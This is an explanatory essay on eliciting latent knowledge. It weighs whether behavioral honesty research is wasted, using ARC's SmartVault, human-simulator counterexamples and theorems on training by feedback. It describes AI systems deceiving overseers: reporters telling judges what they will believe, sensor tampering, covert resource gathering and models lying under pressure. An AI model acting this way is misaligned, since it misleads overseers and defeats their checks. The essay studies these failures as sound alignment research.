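# Is behavioral honesty research wasted without a worst-case way to elicit what an AI knows?

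## What the dispute is about

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. An AI model, a program that learns its behavior from data, may work out facts about the world that the person questioning it can neither observe nor check. These facts are the model's latent knowledge, and ELK is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including these facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment.

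Many researchers approach honesty more directly, by questioning a model, judging its answers, and adjusting the model to give more of the answers they judged honest. ARC objects that a model that says whatever a human judge would believe scores as well as a model that says what it knows, as long as the judge is right. Once a system knows more than its judges, the two kinds of model can give different answers, and the scores will not show the difference. ARC therefore wants a worst-case solution, meaning a training method that yields honest answers however training happens to shape the model's internals. Prosaic researchers use experiments to look for alignment methods for present kinds of AI, and do not require the methods to work in every conceivable case. They expect methods that do well on real models to keep working well enough, or for long enough. If only a worst-case solution is good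 enough, their work on honesty may look wasted.

Honesty here means saying what one believes, and truthfulness means saying what is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines both mathematically. A model can be honest but wrong if its belief is mistaken, and it can also say something false when it has the correct information. The writer Scott Alexander gives an imagined example in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). A language model is asked about breaking a mirror and answers that it brings seven years of bad luck. When asked whether that is true, the model replies that this is a superstition. It already had the correct information, but its training rewarded likely continuations of text, and the superstition was the likelier one.

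Philosophers disagree about whether a program can "know" or "believe" anything. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define "know". They work with cases where it is hard to avoid saying that the model knows a fact, because its correct predictions depend on that fact even though its answer contradicts it.

### The SmartVault

ARC's main example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors and moving parts that can stop a thief. No person knows how to operate all of it, so an AI operates it by searching through possible plans. A part of the system called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate the forecast footage as good if the diamond is on its pedestal and bad if the pedestal is empty. Another model learns to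 predict these ratings, so that the search can cover more plans than anyone could watch. The AI then carries out the plan with the highest-rated footage.

People can follow a short plan step by step, but they can judge a long plan with many parts moving at once only by its footage, which can be misleading. The plan may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. This can go wrong even if nobody builds in a wish to deceive, because the search selects plans whose footage people will like, and taping a photograph over the lens produces such footage.

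Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras is worth doing but not enough. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might get around all the sensors, and relying on ever more cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is dangerous in any case.

ARC is hopeful because the predictor has the missing fact. To forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken it, the predictor must somehow represent the photograph over the lens. ARC adds a second output to the same network, the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions in words, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. An honest "no" would be enough for the people in charge to reject the plan without learning how the tampering worked, and ARC does not require the reporter to explain it. The questions are plain ones whose answers would be obvious to anyone who knew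 what had happened in the room.

Training the reporter is the hard part, because people can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand. ARC's simplest proposal starts with those situations. A weak AI runs the vault, clumsily enough that any tampering is obvious. People label what happened, and the developers train the reporter on those labels, hoping it will also answer honestly about plans nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues found this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the scene and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

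### Two reporters with the same score

At least two quite different reporters could come out of this training.

The direct translator puts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every position in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the positions that hold the diamond and looks up which human category they fall under. This translation is short, but it could be very long if the predictor used stranger concepts that did not map simply onto human ones, a difficulty called ontology mismatch.

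The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the forecast footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. It doesn't use anything else the predictor has inferred.

Suppose people label 1,000 training questions about the vault and get every label right. The direct translator answers from the predictor's knowledge and matches all 1,000 labels. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe, and it also matches all 1,000 because the people were right every time. Since both fit the labels equally well, which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of training to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one that would be, and that this is reason enough to worry.

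Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 labels are wrong in a predictable way. In those 10 scenes, a photograph over the lens fooled the labelers into writing that the diamond was safe. The simulator reproduces the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the translator reports the thefts and scores 990. Training moves a model toward higher scores, so training now favors the simulator. The mistakes have to be predictable for this to happen, because a random labeling error lowers both reporters' scores by a point.

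Christiano and colleagues discuss error rates as low as one in a billion, because even rare mistakes have many chances to appear in a very large training set. They suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, having another AI point out how the labeler might have made a mistake, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the result. They consider mistaken labels more tractable than the tie at 1,000, which worries them more because no amount of care in labeling can break it.

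After training, a stronger AI takes over the vault and people ask the reporter 1,000 new questions. In 50 of them, the plan involves tampering that no person could detect. The simulator reports all 50 diamonds safe, so it gets 950 answers right. The translator gets all 1,000 right, provided the predictor understood the tampering. A person who marks the same answers by watching the footage will instead give the simulator 1,000 and the translator 950.

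| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training questions, every label correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The same questions, 10 labels predictably wrong | 990 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 later questions, marked against the facts | 1,000 | 950 |
| The same later questions, marked by a person watching the footage | 950 | 1,000 |

In the bottom row, the honest reporter's 50 warnings look like 50 errors, and developers who used those marks in training would push the model toward the simulator. The simulator's 50 failures fall on exactly the plans that look safe but aren't, unlike the scattered errors of an ordinary 95% score. The vault's AI is searching for plans that look safe, so using a simulator as its reporter does no more to stop it from settling on tampering than asking no questions at all.

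### Judging outputs and reading internals

A behavioral honesty method judges, trains or tests a model's honesty by its outputs alone, without reading its internals. Training a reporter on human labels is one such method. ARC's reporter does use the predictor's internal computation, but training it this way still counts as behavioral because its score depends only on its answers.

Current methods of this kind train or test language models. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains a model to follow its main answer with a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty, as judged by another model. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models by comparing what each stated under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions about the same facts, and counted a contradiction as a lie.

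None of the models the benchmark tested, all from early 2025 or before, was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power got more facts right but did not lie less, which is a good reason to measure honesty separately from truthfulness. However, the benchmark takes a model's unpressured answer as its belief, so a human simulator could score very well by giving an answer humans would believe and repeating it under pressure. This is not a defect in a test of lying about checkable facts, but it means that even a perfect score would leave ARC's question open.

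The alternative is to examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces when it processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to read a property such as truth from them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their probes usually recovered the model's knowledge independently of its output, especially from the middle layers of the network.

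Internal methods are exposed to ARC's problem too, not just behavioral ones. If a single unit in the network represented "the diamond is in the room", researchers could look at it. But in the cases Christiano and colleagues consider hard, a familiar concept corresponds to an enormously complicated function of the internals. Researchers must then choose among many possible interpretations, and may settle on one that matches what a person expected to find. Christiano and colleagues see reading a model's internals and training it to answer as closely related approaches. They draw a sharper distinction between methods that must work in every case and methods that researchers develop on the models they have.

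The two camps also borrow from each other. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) start from the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator and develop a behavioral method. They label each training example with a description of the judge that evaluated it, including the judge's flaws. They then condition the trained model on a description of a better judge than any in the training data.

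### Three claims in one word

To call behavioral honesty research wasted is to run together three claims:

1. No behavioral method guarantees honesty.
2. Behavioral methods will in fact fail for superhuman systems, those that know and can do more than the people judging them.
3. Research on behavioral methods therefore has no value now.

There is no guarantee because even a perfect score, 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000 in the example, does not rule out the simulator. Friedl and colleagues have proved a theorem to this effect for training by feedback on behavior, though how widely it applies depends on its conditions. A prosaic researcher can accept all of this, since experimental methods seldom come with guarantees.

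Anyone who says the methods will fail is predicting that training real networks will, at some level of capability, produce something like the simulator. The tie at 1,000 does not show this. The outcome also depends on whether the inductive bias favors the simulator, how many predictable mistakes the labels contain, and whether honesty learned on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Christiano and colleagues think the training methods they could assemble at short notice would plausibly work in practice for straightforward cases, including ontology mismatch. They expect that the same methods would almost certainly break down for large enough models that have learned to carry out optimization of their own, searching for whatever best achieves some goal. However, they do not rely on these forecasts to reject a method. In their way of working, one side proposes a training method and the other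 looks for a plausible case where it fails. They reject the method as soon as they find such a case, however likely or unlikely it is.

Even if behavioral honesty methods were certain to fail later, that would not settle whether the research is worth people's time now. A method that fails on superhuman systems may still protect people who use weaker ones, or show where failure begins. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, argued for building truthful language models partly as practice for the harder problem, but acknowledged that the case depends on assumptions, such as transformative AI arriving fairly slowly. Christiano and colleagues do not call experimental work worthless either. They write that if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters on varied data and treat a plan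 as suspect if any of them reported tampering.

So a person can believe that nothing guarantees honesty and still expect behavioral methods to work, or expect them to fail eventually and still want the research done. The following sections examine each claim, as well as whether the lack of a guarantee means the methods will fail and whether their failure would mean the research was wasted.

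## The case that one counterexample is enough

Paul Christiano, first author of ARC's ELK report, explained in *My research methodology* (2021) why he rejects a training method as soon as he can think of one plausible way for it to fail. He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding it depend on facts about neural networks that researchers are still working out, such as what they learn and how they change as they grow. Christiano thinks people should be able to get a machine they built to do roughly what they want, however those facts turn out. He therefore looks for a training method for which nobody can describe a plausible failure. The method must also be competitive, meaning it costs little more than training the same AI without it.

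### A round of the game

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder, who proposes training methods, and a breaker, who looks for cases where they fail. With the SmartVault, a round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a method: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside and how the people labeling the data reach their answers. In ARC's case, both use a Bayes net, a web of linked variables in which learning the value of one changes the probabilities of others. The predictor's net and the people's net contain different variables.
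3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in this case. It is the direct translator, which works out the values of the people's variables from the predictor's.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. It is the human simulator, which takes only the footage and the actions and works out what the people's own net would conclude from them.
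5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible, either by asking for details until a contradiction appears or by showing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the breaker with a new case or the builder with a new method. ARC's report goes through several more of these rounds. ARC hopes to end up with either a method that works on paper and is ready for experiments, or a case that defeats every method anyone can think of.

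The last step can change a breaker's story considerably. *My research methodology* gives the example of a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand. In Christiano's first story of how the method could fail, the AI predicted everything, including human behavior, by simulating atoms. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the AI could still reason in terms that were lower-level than human concepts, or just alien to people, and that was enough to bring back the original difficulty.

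The breaker must also show that the reporter's answer is dishonest, not just mistaken. Suppose the vault is going to replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the reporter says the diamond will still be there. Christiano and colleagues count this as a failure only if it meets three conditions.

The model has to understand the question, which it does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what they mean by "diamond" or "still in the room".

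In a counterexample, the answer has to be unambiguously wrong, so the breaker cannot use borderline cases. People could argue about whether a strawberry that an AI assembled from scratch was really a strawberry, but anyone who knew about the swap would agree that the original diamond was no longer in the room.

Finally, the model has to know that its answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. The vault's predictor expects to see a diamond on camera because it expects a fake to be there, so it meets this condition. If the fake had fooled the predictor too, the reporter would have been honest but wrong, and the breaker would not have won.

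ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, so people have to judge whether a case meets these conditions. Christiano and colleagues would count it as significant progress if ARC had a method whose failures left room for debate about what the model knew.

### Why the case need only be plausible

Christiano and colleagues allow a test case in which the predictor does all its reasoning with a Bayes net, though they do not think a real network will. They allow it because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, and a method that is supposed to work however training shapes the predictor has to work there too. They also think a realistic predictor would probably use something like a Bayes net for some of its reasoning. They argue that it would be strange if a method worked on a large, messy network but failed on a tidy one, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter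 to lie.

Christiano adds in *My research methodology* that he has not seen any alignment method that works only if the network is complicated. A bigger network is more likely to have some part that researchers can easily understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout. One commenter had the opposite worry, that methods would work on toy cases and then fail on real ones. Christiano also thinks this is the more likely problem, and his answer is to try harder cases once a method can handle the simple ones. Failing with a Bayes net is therefore enough to rule a method out, but a method that passes still has to be tested on harder cases.

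The bar for plausibility is low. Christiano told another commenter that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. A third commenter pointed out that the lower the bar, the closer ARC comes to demanding that failure be logically impossible. Christiano agreed that there was a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line.

Because the breaker can win so easily, a win is weak evidence about what will actually happen. In one of Christiano's own stories, an AI trained on human feedback secretly gathers resources and uses them to show people a convincing fiction on camera. He thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain, and that it might take a long time. He still considers the story enough reason to look for a different method.

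### Testing the reasons for the standard

Even if a counterexample is not a forecast, ARC has other reasons to reject a method because of one, and the most urgent is timing. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method which relies on AI being unable to outwit people could work until AI reaches about human level and then fail soon afterwards, before anyone had time to develop another.

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) gives a reason to expect this when people train AI on human judgments. Human errors are systematic, so the best way to predict people's answers is to predict their errors too. The ten mislabeled SmartVault scenes favored the human simulator for the same reason. The argument barely applies when every label is correct.

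Whether one counterexample is enough depends partly on how often training would produce a bad model. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that when a misaligned AI is looking for a way past its overseers, closing most of the gaps achieves very little, because the AI will use one that remains. But the training process isn't trying to get past anyone, so if half the models it might find were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often confuse these two situations, and says he did so himself until the day before he wrote the post.

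The SmartVault involves both. When training could produce either of two reporters that fit the labels equally well, nothing is working against the developers, and the counterexample shows only that they could get the wrong one. The search for plans is different. If the reporter is honest about 999 of every 1,000 plans and the search covers a million, the reporter will wrongly call about 1,000 of them safe. If one of those has the best footage, the vault will carry it out. Worst-case thinking makes much more sense here, because the search can select for the reporter's rare failures.

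The argument from timing also depends on how quickly AI improves. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as those systems gradually become more intelligent, so alignment never has to hold through one drastic jump. He does not find this very reassuring, because he also expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones.

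Even slow progress would be dangerous if the problems stayed hidden. ARC's second reason is that clear warnings may not come until the danger is very close. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that many problems will not show up in weaker systems. One such problem is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. If this deception appears about as early as the average problem, then roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after the deception does, when the AI may already be hiding things.

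Christiano agrees with part of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. But he rejects the idea that researchers can learn nothing from experiments before then. They can study deception in advance, and if they solve it, they can study the problems it would have hidden. So the lack of warnings is a poor reason to give up on experiments, though it is a good reason to think about failures early. The two kinds of work can also help each other. For example, a counterexample gives experimenters something specific to watch for.

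ARC also works on paper because it is faster than running experiments. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many training methods on paper in the time it would take to try one out. They can also examine problems that are hard to produce in experiments because the available models are too weak. A commenter on *My research methodology* doubted that this makes the task easier, because finding one story of failure is quick, but a worst-case solution has to survive every plausible story, and checking that probably requires understanding how the method behaves anyway. The objection seems right. ARC can quickly reject methods but not confirm them, and some of the rejected methods might have worked on every network anyone would ever build.

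The best argument for the standard is that developers could rely on a solution to ELK that met it without having to predict what future AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive. Shlegeris compares this to public-key cryptography, whose inventors assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message, even though most messages have no eavesdropper. A method that keeps messages private under that assumption also works under easier conditions, but the reverse may not be true.

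This only helps if a solution exists, and ARC itself is unsure whether one does. If none exists, every method will fail the test. Developers who are going to build powerful AI anyway would still have to choose a method and would need some other way to compare them.

### Working on the worst case without expecting it

There is another reason to study bad cases, and it does not require anyone to think that they are likely. Shlegeris imagines that humanity's chance of success, p, is a logistic function of the difference between the progress made on alignment, a, and the difficulty of the problem, d:

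p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Extra work therefore helps most when success and failure are about equally likely. A fairly optimistic person should prepare for a harder problem than they expect, and a very pessimistic person for an easier one.

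Christiano seems to be the optimist. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that his research is about cases where almost everything goes wrong, but that much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier worlds. When Yudkowsky suggested in the comments on *My research methodology* that Christiano was counting on alignment techniques that did not exist yet, Christiano replied that he was much more optimistic than Yudkowsky about such techniques, and called this their most interesting or important disagreement. But more of the gap between their estimates of success came from Christiano's view that "winging it" was much more likely than Yudkowsky thought to work for long enough that early AI systems would have completely changed the situation.

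He also wants researchers to do theoretical and applied work in parallel. He thinks there is a good chance ("50%?") that no big theoretical insights are coming and that empirical work is all that matters, so it would be a mistake to wait for theory. Experiments may also reveal problems nobody has thought of, or facts that make alignment easier, and they give researchers practice they need.

Even if ARC found a method that was very good on paper, Christiano would expect the applied work to need orders of magnitude more investment than the theory did. Someone would have to measure, for example, whether the method made training 1.01 times as expensive or 101 times. At best, he expects convincing arguments that the method is safe and several years in which people have tried and failed to find a plausible way for it to go wrong, but not a proof. Wei Dai, who has worked on cryptography, asked what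 else Christiano would want before trusting such a method with a system that might become superintelligent. Christiano's answer included a lot of experimental work, such as giving the model inputs designed to make it fail and changing its training in ways that seem as harmful as possible without breaking the method's assumptions.

Christiano and colleagues say that people more optimistic than they are seem to believe one of two things. Some think ELK will turn out to be easy, perhaps because models trained on questions people can answer will go on to answer harder ones honestly. Others think people can get by with weaker AI systems, which will then help solve the problem for stronger ones. ARC's counterexample does not refute either belief. Christiano and colleagues would rather not rely on either, and they expect theoretical work to be useful even if one of them is true.

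These views are hard to reconcile with the claim that experimental work in general is wasted. But behavioral honesty research is only one kind of experimental work, and Christiano does not defend every kind. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* says that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers are drawn to the easiest problems. We can't tell from his 50% whether a particular honesty project is one of them.

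### The critics who come closer to "wasted"

The claim that the research is wasted is closer to the views of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) reviews a series of research programs and argues that most of them avoid the central problem, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it met in training, but its alignment will not. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who invented birth control.

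Soares applies this to truthfulness in an imaginary conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked on a proposal for truthful AI. Soares argues that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. A plan to make AI truthful therefore assumes that someone has already solved the hard part. The person mainly responsible for writing the proposal's appendix on alignment replied that they had never meant truthfulness training as a plan for solving the central problems, and that they expected to run into many of the same difficulties as everyone else.

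He has similar doubts about ELK. After the sharp left turn, an AI might gain new abilities by some route other than gradient descent, the usual method of training a network through many small adjustments, and developers could then find the AI hard to correct. Its concepts might also change too fast for the reporter to interpret. If the reporter became powerful enough to keep up, the developers would have to keep it honest through a sharp left turn of its own. By this argument, a researcher who gave up behavioral methods to work on ELK would still not be addressing the main problem.

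Soares says most newcomers to the field take up research that "seems doomed to me", because its goals have so little to do with the hard parts. He is particularly critical of people who train a language model to answer questions about morality and conclude that alignment is easy. But he calls the people he criticizes virtuous, says he has probably misunderstood some of their plans, and supports more work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

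Yudkowsky is harsher, writing in *AGI Ruin* that the field is not making real progress and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. His specific objection to behavioral methods is that an AI that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive the people who inspect them, so they cannot learn from its behavior anything it wants to hide.

Christiano replied to Soares in the comments that researchers should find the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and try to solve those, and that the sharp left turn was too vague for this. ARC does consider ways an AI's abilities could carry over to new situations. A model might, for instance, draw longer chains of logical deductions or keep learning by trial and error after its developers release it. ARC then asks whether a proposed alignment method would carry over as well. Christiano also discussed several ways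 a model could improve without gradient descent, including running its own search for better strategies and designing new algorithms. He thought some of these were real problems but saw none that ruled out ARC's approach.

Another commenter objected that this assumes researchers can already describe the problem concretely, when finding the right description may be the hardest part. If so, ARC could solve one well-defined problem after another and never reach the one that matters. Christiano replied that he wanted concrete examples of alignment methods that fail because of a sharp left turn, which did not have to be formal. He said he knew of none, because existing methods all fail for more basic reasons.

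This disagreement is about how AI will develop and how to do research on it, and has little to do with the human simulator. A person can accept ARC's counterexample and still doubt that there will be a sharp left turn. Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, two of the researchers Soares criticized, both doubted it. Shah thought it unlikely and preferred to work on the situations he expected, and Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of about 20%.

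People were still arguing about these forecasts in 2026. In the discussion of *Reevaluating "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in 2026*, one side argued against Yudkowsky that smart people who disagreed with him had predicted the course of AI quite precisely. A commenter replied that this was basically true only of Christiano, and that his predictions weren't hugely better than Yudkowsky's. The commenter also reported that Christiano had told them a few days earlier that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual rise to very powerful AI. If the takeoff is fast, developers will have less time to replace a method that breaks, which strengthens ARC's argument from timing.

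Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that some safety research may be worse than wasted. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to let anyone deploy an AI while they can see that it has an unsolved safety problem. Solving the problems they can see therefore brings powerful AI closer while the ones they have overlooked remain, so Dai thinks work on the most obvious problems has "low or even negative expected value".

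Lying about facts that users can check is an obvious problem. A human simulator is much less obvious, because its answers satisfy everyone who can check them. Dai's argument would count against behavioral methods if they fixed the lying and persuaded leaders that the human simulator was fixed too. It would count in favor of behavioral research that helped leaders see the difference. But the argument only works if visible problems delay deployment. On the MASK benchmark, models that companies had already released frequently lied under pressure, so this kind of dishonesty does not seem to have delayed their release.

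## A theorem on training by feedback

ARC introduced the human simulator as a counterexample set in one imaginary vault, and did not define "know". In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues define belief and honesty, then prove that training by feedback can produce such a simulator in any setting that meets certain conditions.

### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues describe an agent and its surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows that mostly run from causes to effects. One of their examples is a weather reporter. A simple diagram for such a reporter needs five variables:

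- Y, the weather in a town, which is sunshine, rain or fog
- X, the readings on the reporter's instruments, which depend on Y
- Q, the question someone asks
- D, the reporter's answer, which depends on X and Q
- U, the reporter's score, which is 1 if the answer matches the weather and 0 if it doesn't

Y, X and Q are chance variables, and the diagram gives the probability of each of their values. D is a decision variable, so the agent determines the probabilities of D's values by following a policy, a rule for choosing an answer based on what the agent observes. U is the utility variable, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected U.

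Developers can change one part of the diagram without changing the rest, for instance by moving the reporter to a town where it rains nine days in ten. Friedl and colleagues call each version of the diagram a distribution, written σ. Training uses a set of distributions, S. An agent is robustly capable on S if it follows a best policy in every distribution in S.

A variable is observable if the developers can see its value, and latent if they can't. Developers who live in the town can check the weather and work out U. If they ask about a remote mountain instead, the weather there is latent for them, although the reporter may be able to infer it from its instruments.

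A training strategy consists of an objective that the developers can compute from observable variables, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. To solve ELK, a strategy must produce a robustly capable agent that answers honestly, even about latent variables.

### When honest answers are true

The definitions of honesty and truthfulness use two diagrams, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the agent represents it. The answer D = y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the value that the agent finds most likely:

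Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

Pr_A is a probability in the agent's own model, and o is everything the agent observes when it answers. Suppose the reporter assigns a probability of 60% to sunshine and 20% each to rain and fog. The honest answer is "sunshine", even though the reporter assigns a 40% chance to that answer being wrong. Friedl and colleagues chose a definition about single answers because language models usually assert things without listing probabilities.

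They use two football referees to show that an honest statement can be false. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their wrong calls. The other has perfect linesmen but thinks they have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest, but the first doesn't have enough information, and the second has it but misunderstands the situation.

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of mistake. The agent's observations o must settle the answer, so that Pr*(Y = y* | o) = 1, where Pr* is the real probability and y* is the true value. Linesmen who are right 99% of the time do not meet this condition. The agent must also be capable enough. If its observations settle the answer, then in suitable environments there is a level of capability above which the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

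The proof relies on Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They showed that an agent which does well across a large enough set of changed environments must have learned an approximate causal model of them. They imagine mixing different changes to the environment in varying proportions and noting where the agent's best decision switches. These switching points reveal which variables cause which, and how strongly. If the agent's expected score never falls more than a small amount δ below the best possible, the errors in the model are at most roughly proportional to δ. Friedl and colleagues conclude that

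Pr_A(Y = y* | o) ≥ 1 − Cδ

for some constant C. Once Cδ is below one half, the agent gives the true value a higher probability than any other, so its honest answer is true.

The theorem inherits some restrictions from Richens and Everitt. It leaves out a few finely tuned diagrams, it applies only to tasks where the best policy depends on the state of the world, and the answer must not affect anything that helps determine the score. A SmartVault reporter can meet the last condition while people are scoring its answers about recorded scenes. That condition is harder to meet once the vault uses those answers to choose a plan.

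Within these limits, the theorem supports behavioral methods. When developers reward true answers, they also reward honest ones, at least from capable agents with enough information. But they can do this only for questions whose answers they can check.

### The engineer who labels code

Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram to study what happens on other questions. The variable E is the answer the evaluator considers right, and the agent scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator. This is ARC's human simulator, except that the evaluator can also be a machine.

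In their main example, an agent reads snippets of computer code and predicts whether each is correct. A human engineer provides the labels. The developers hope the agent will go on to recognize subtle faults that the engineer would miss. Here are some invented snippets:

| Snippet | In fact | Engineer's label | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: returns the larger of two numbers | correct | correct | correct | correct |
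| Training: should detect even numbers but detects odd ones | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Training: finds an average by dividing the total by one more than the number of items | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Later: searches a sorted list, but fails on enormous lists because it adds two positions and gets a number too large to store | incorrect | correct | incorrect | correct |

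Assume the agent understands the fault in the last snippet. Both agents score three out of three in training. Their answers differ only on the search, where the engineer would give the point to the simulator.

Lemma 1 describes this situation for any two goals, U and Ũ. Suppose they have the same best policies in every distribution in S, which makes training ambiguous between them, but in some distribution outside S, every best policy for Ũ does very badly as measured by U. If training may produce any agent that is robustly capable on S, it may produce one that pursues Ũ outside S. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues take an agent that is best at Ũ in every distribution. That agent is also best at U on S, so training may produce it, but it does very badly as measured by U in the distribution outside S.

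Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. Let U reward the answer most likely to be true, and let Ũ reward agreement with the evaluator. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the two goals have the same best policies there. If the engineer would make a mistake in some other distribution, such as one with faulty searches, the best policies differ there. So even with perfect feedback, training may produce the evaluation simulator.

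Theorem 5.1 covers feedback that already contains mistakes during training. Suppose the developers add many faulty searches to the training set, and the engineer wrongly labels seven in ten of them "correct". The agent can see that a search is faulty, but "correct" is still the label it should expect. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable when the likeliest label differs from the likeliest truth, given what the agent observes:

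argmax_y Pr*(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y Pr*(Y = y | o)

Here argmax_y means the value of y with the highest probability. Answering "correct" earns 0.7 points on average and answering "incorrect" earns 0.3, so every robustly capable agent answers "correct". If the code itself determines the right answer, then by the reasoning behind Theorem 4.1 a capable agent also believes that answer, so answering "correct" is dishonest.

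If the engineer had missed only three faulty searches in ten, the honest answer would have earned 0.7, and the theorem would not apply. Occasional mistakes do no harm in this model unless the agent can identify a group of cases in which the evaluator is usually wrong. A more capable agent may be better at finding such groups. For example, it might notice that the engineer misses nearly all the faults in files longer than 500 lines.

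Theorem 5.1 is stronger than Theorem 5.2 in one way, because under it every robustly capable agent is dishonest, whatever else training favors. But "robustly capable" means getting the best possible score. In the SmartVault example with ten wrong labels, the direct translator scored 990 out of 1,000, so it is not robustly capable, and the theorem does not show whether real training would produce it. Harris and colleagues point out that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoid some of that model's errors and repeat others.

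The proof also concerns only the agent's answers in the training distributions. An agent that copied the engineer on faulty searches and was honest about everything else could also get the best score.

### Predicting an agent from its behavior

An earlier result supports the idea that good behavior in training doesn't determine later behavior. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how much an observer can predict about an AI's choices in a new environment from its behavior in a familiar one. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to give patients the best chance of recovery. Blood pressure also affects the disease. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works on its present patients, and must then choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

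Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that the AI might have learned. The percentages are the chances of a good outcome under each model:

| | A, present patients | B, present patients | A, with the second drug | B, with the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models predict the same observations of the present patients, including how often each outcome occurs at each blood pressure. An AI with either model chooses treatment B for them. With the second drug, an AI with the first model would still choose B, but one with the second model would choose A. Nobody could tell from the AI's record which it would choose.

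The record still narrows the possibilities. In any model that fits it, treatment A is at most 40 percentage points ahead of B for the new patients, whereas without the record the gap could have been 100. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was common in training. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range further. An observer who knows only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, cannot rule out any choice.

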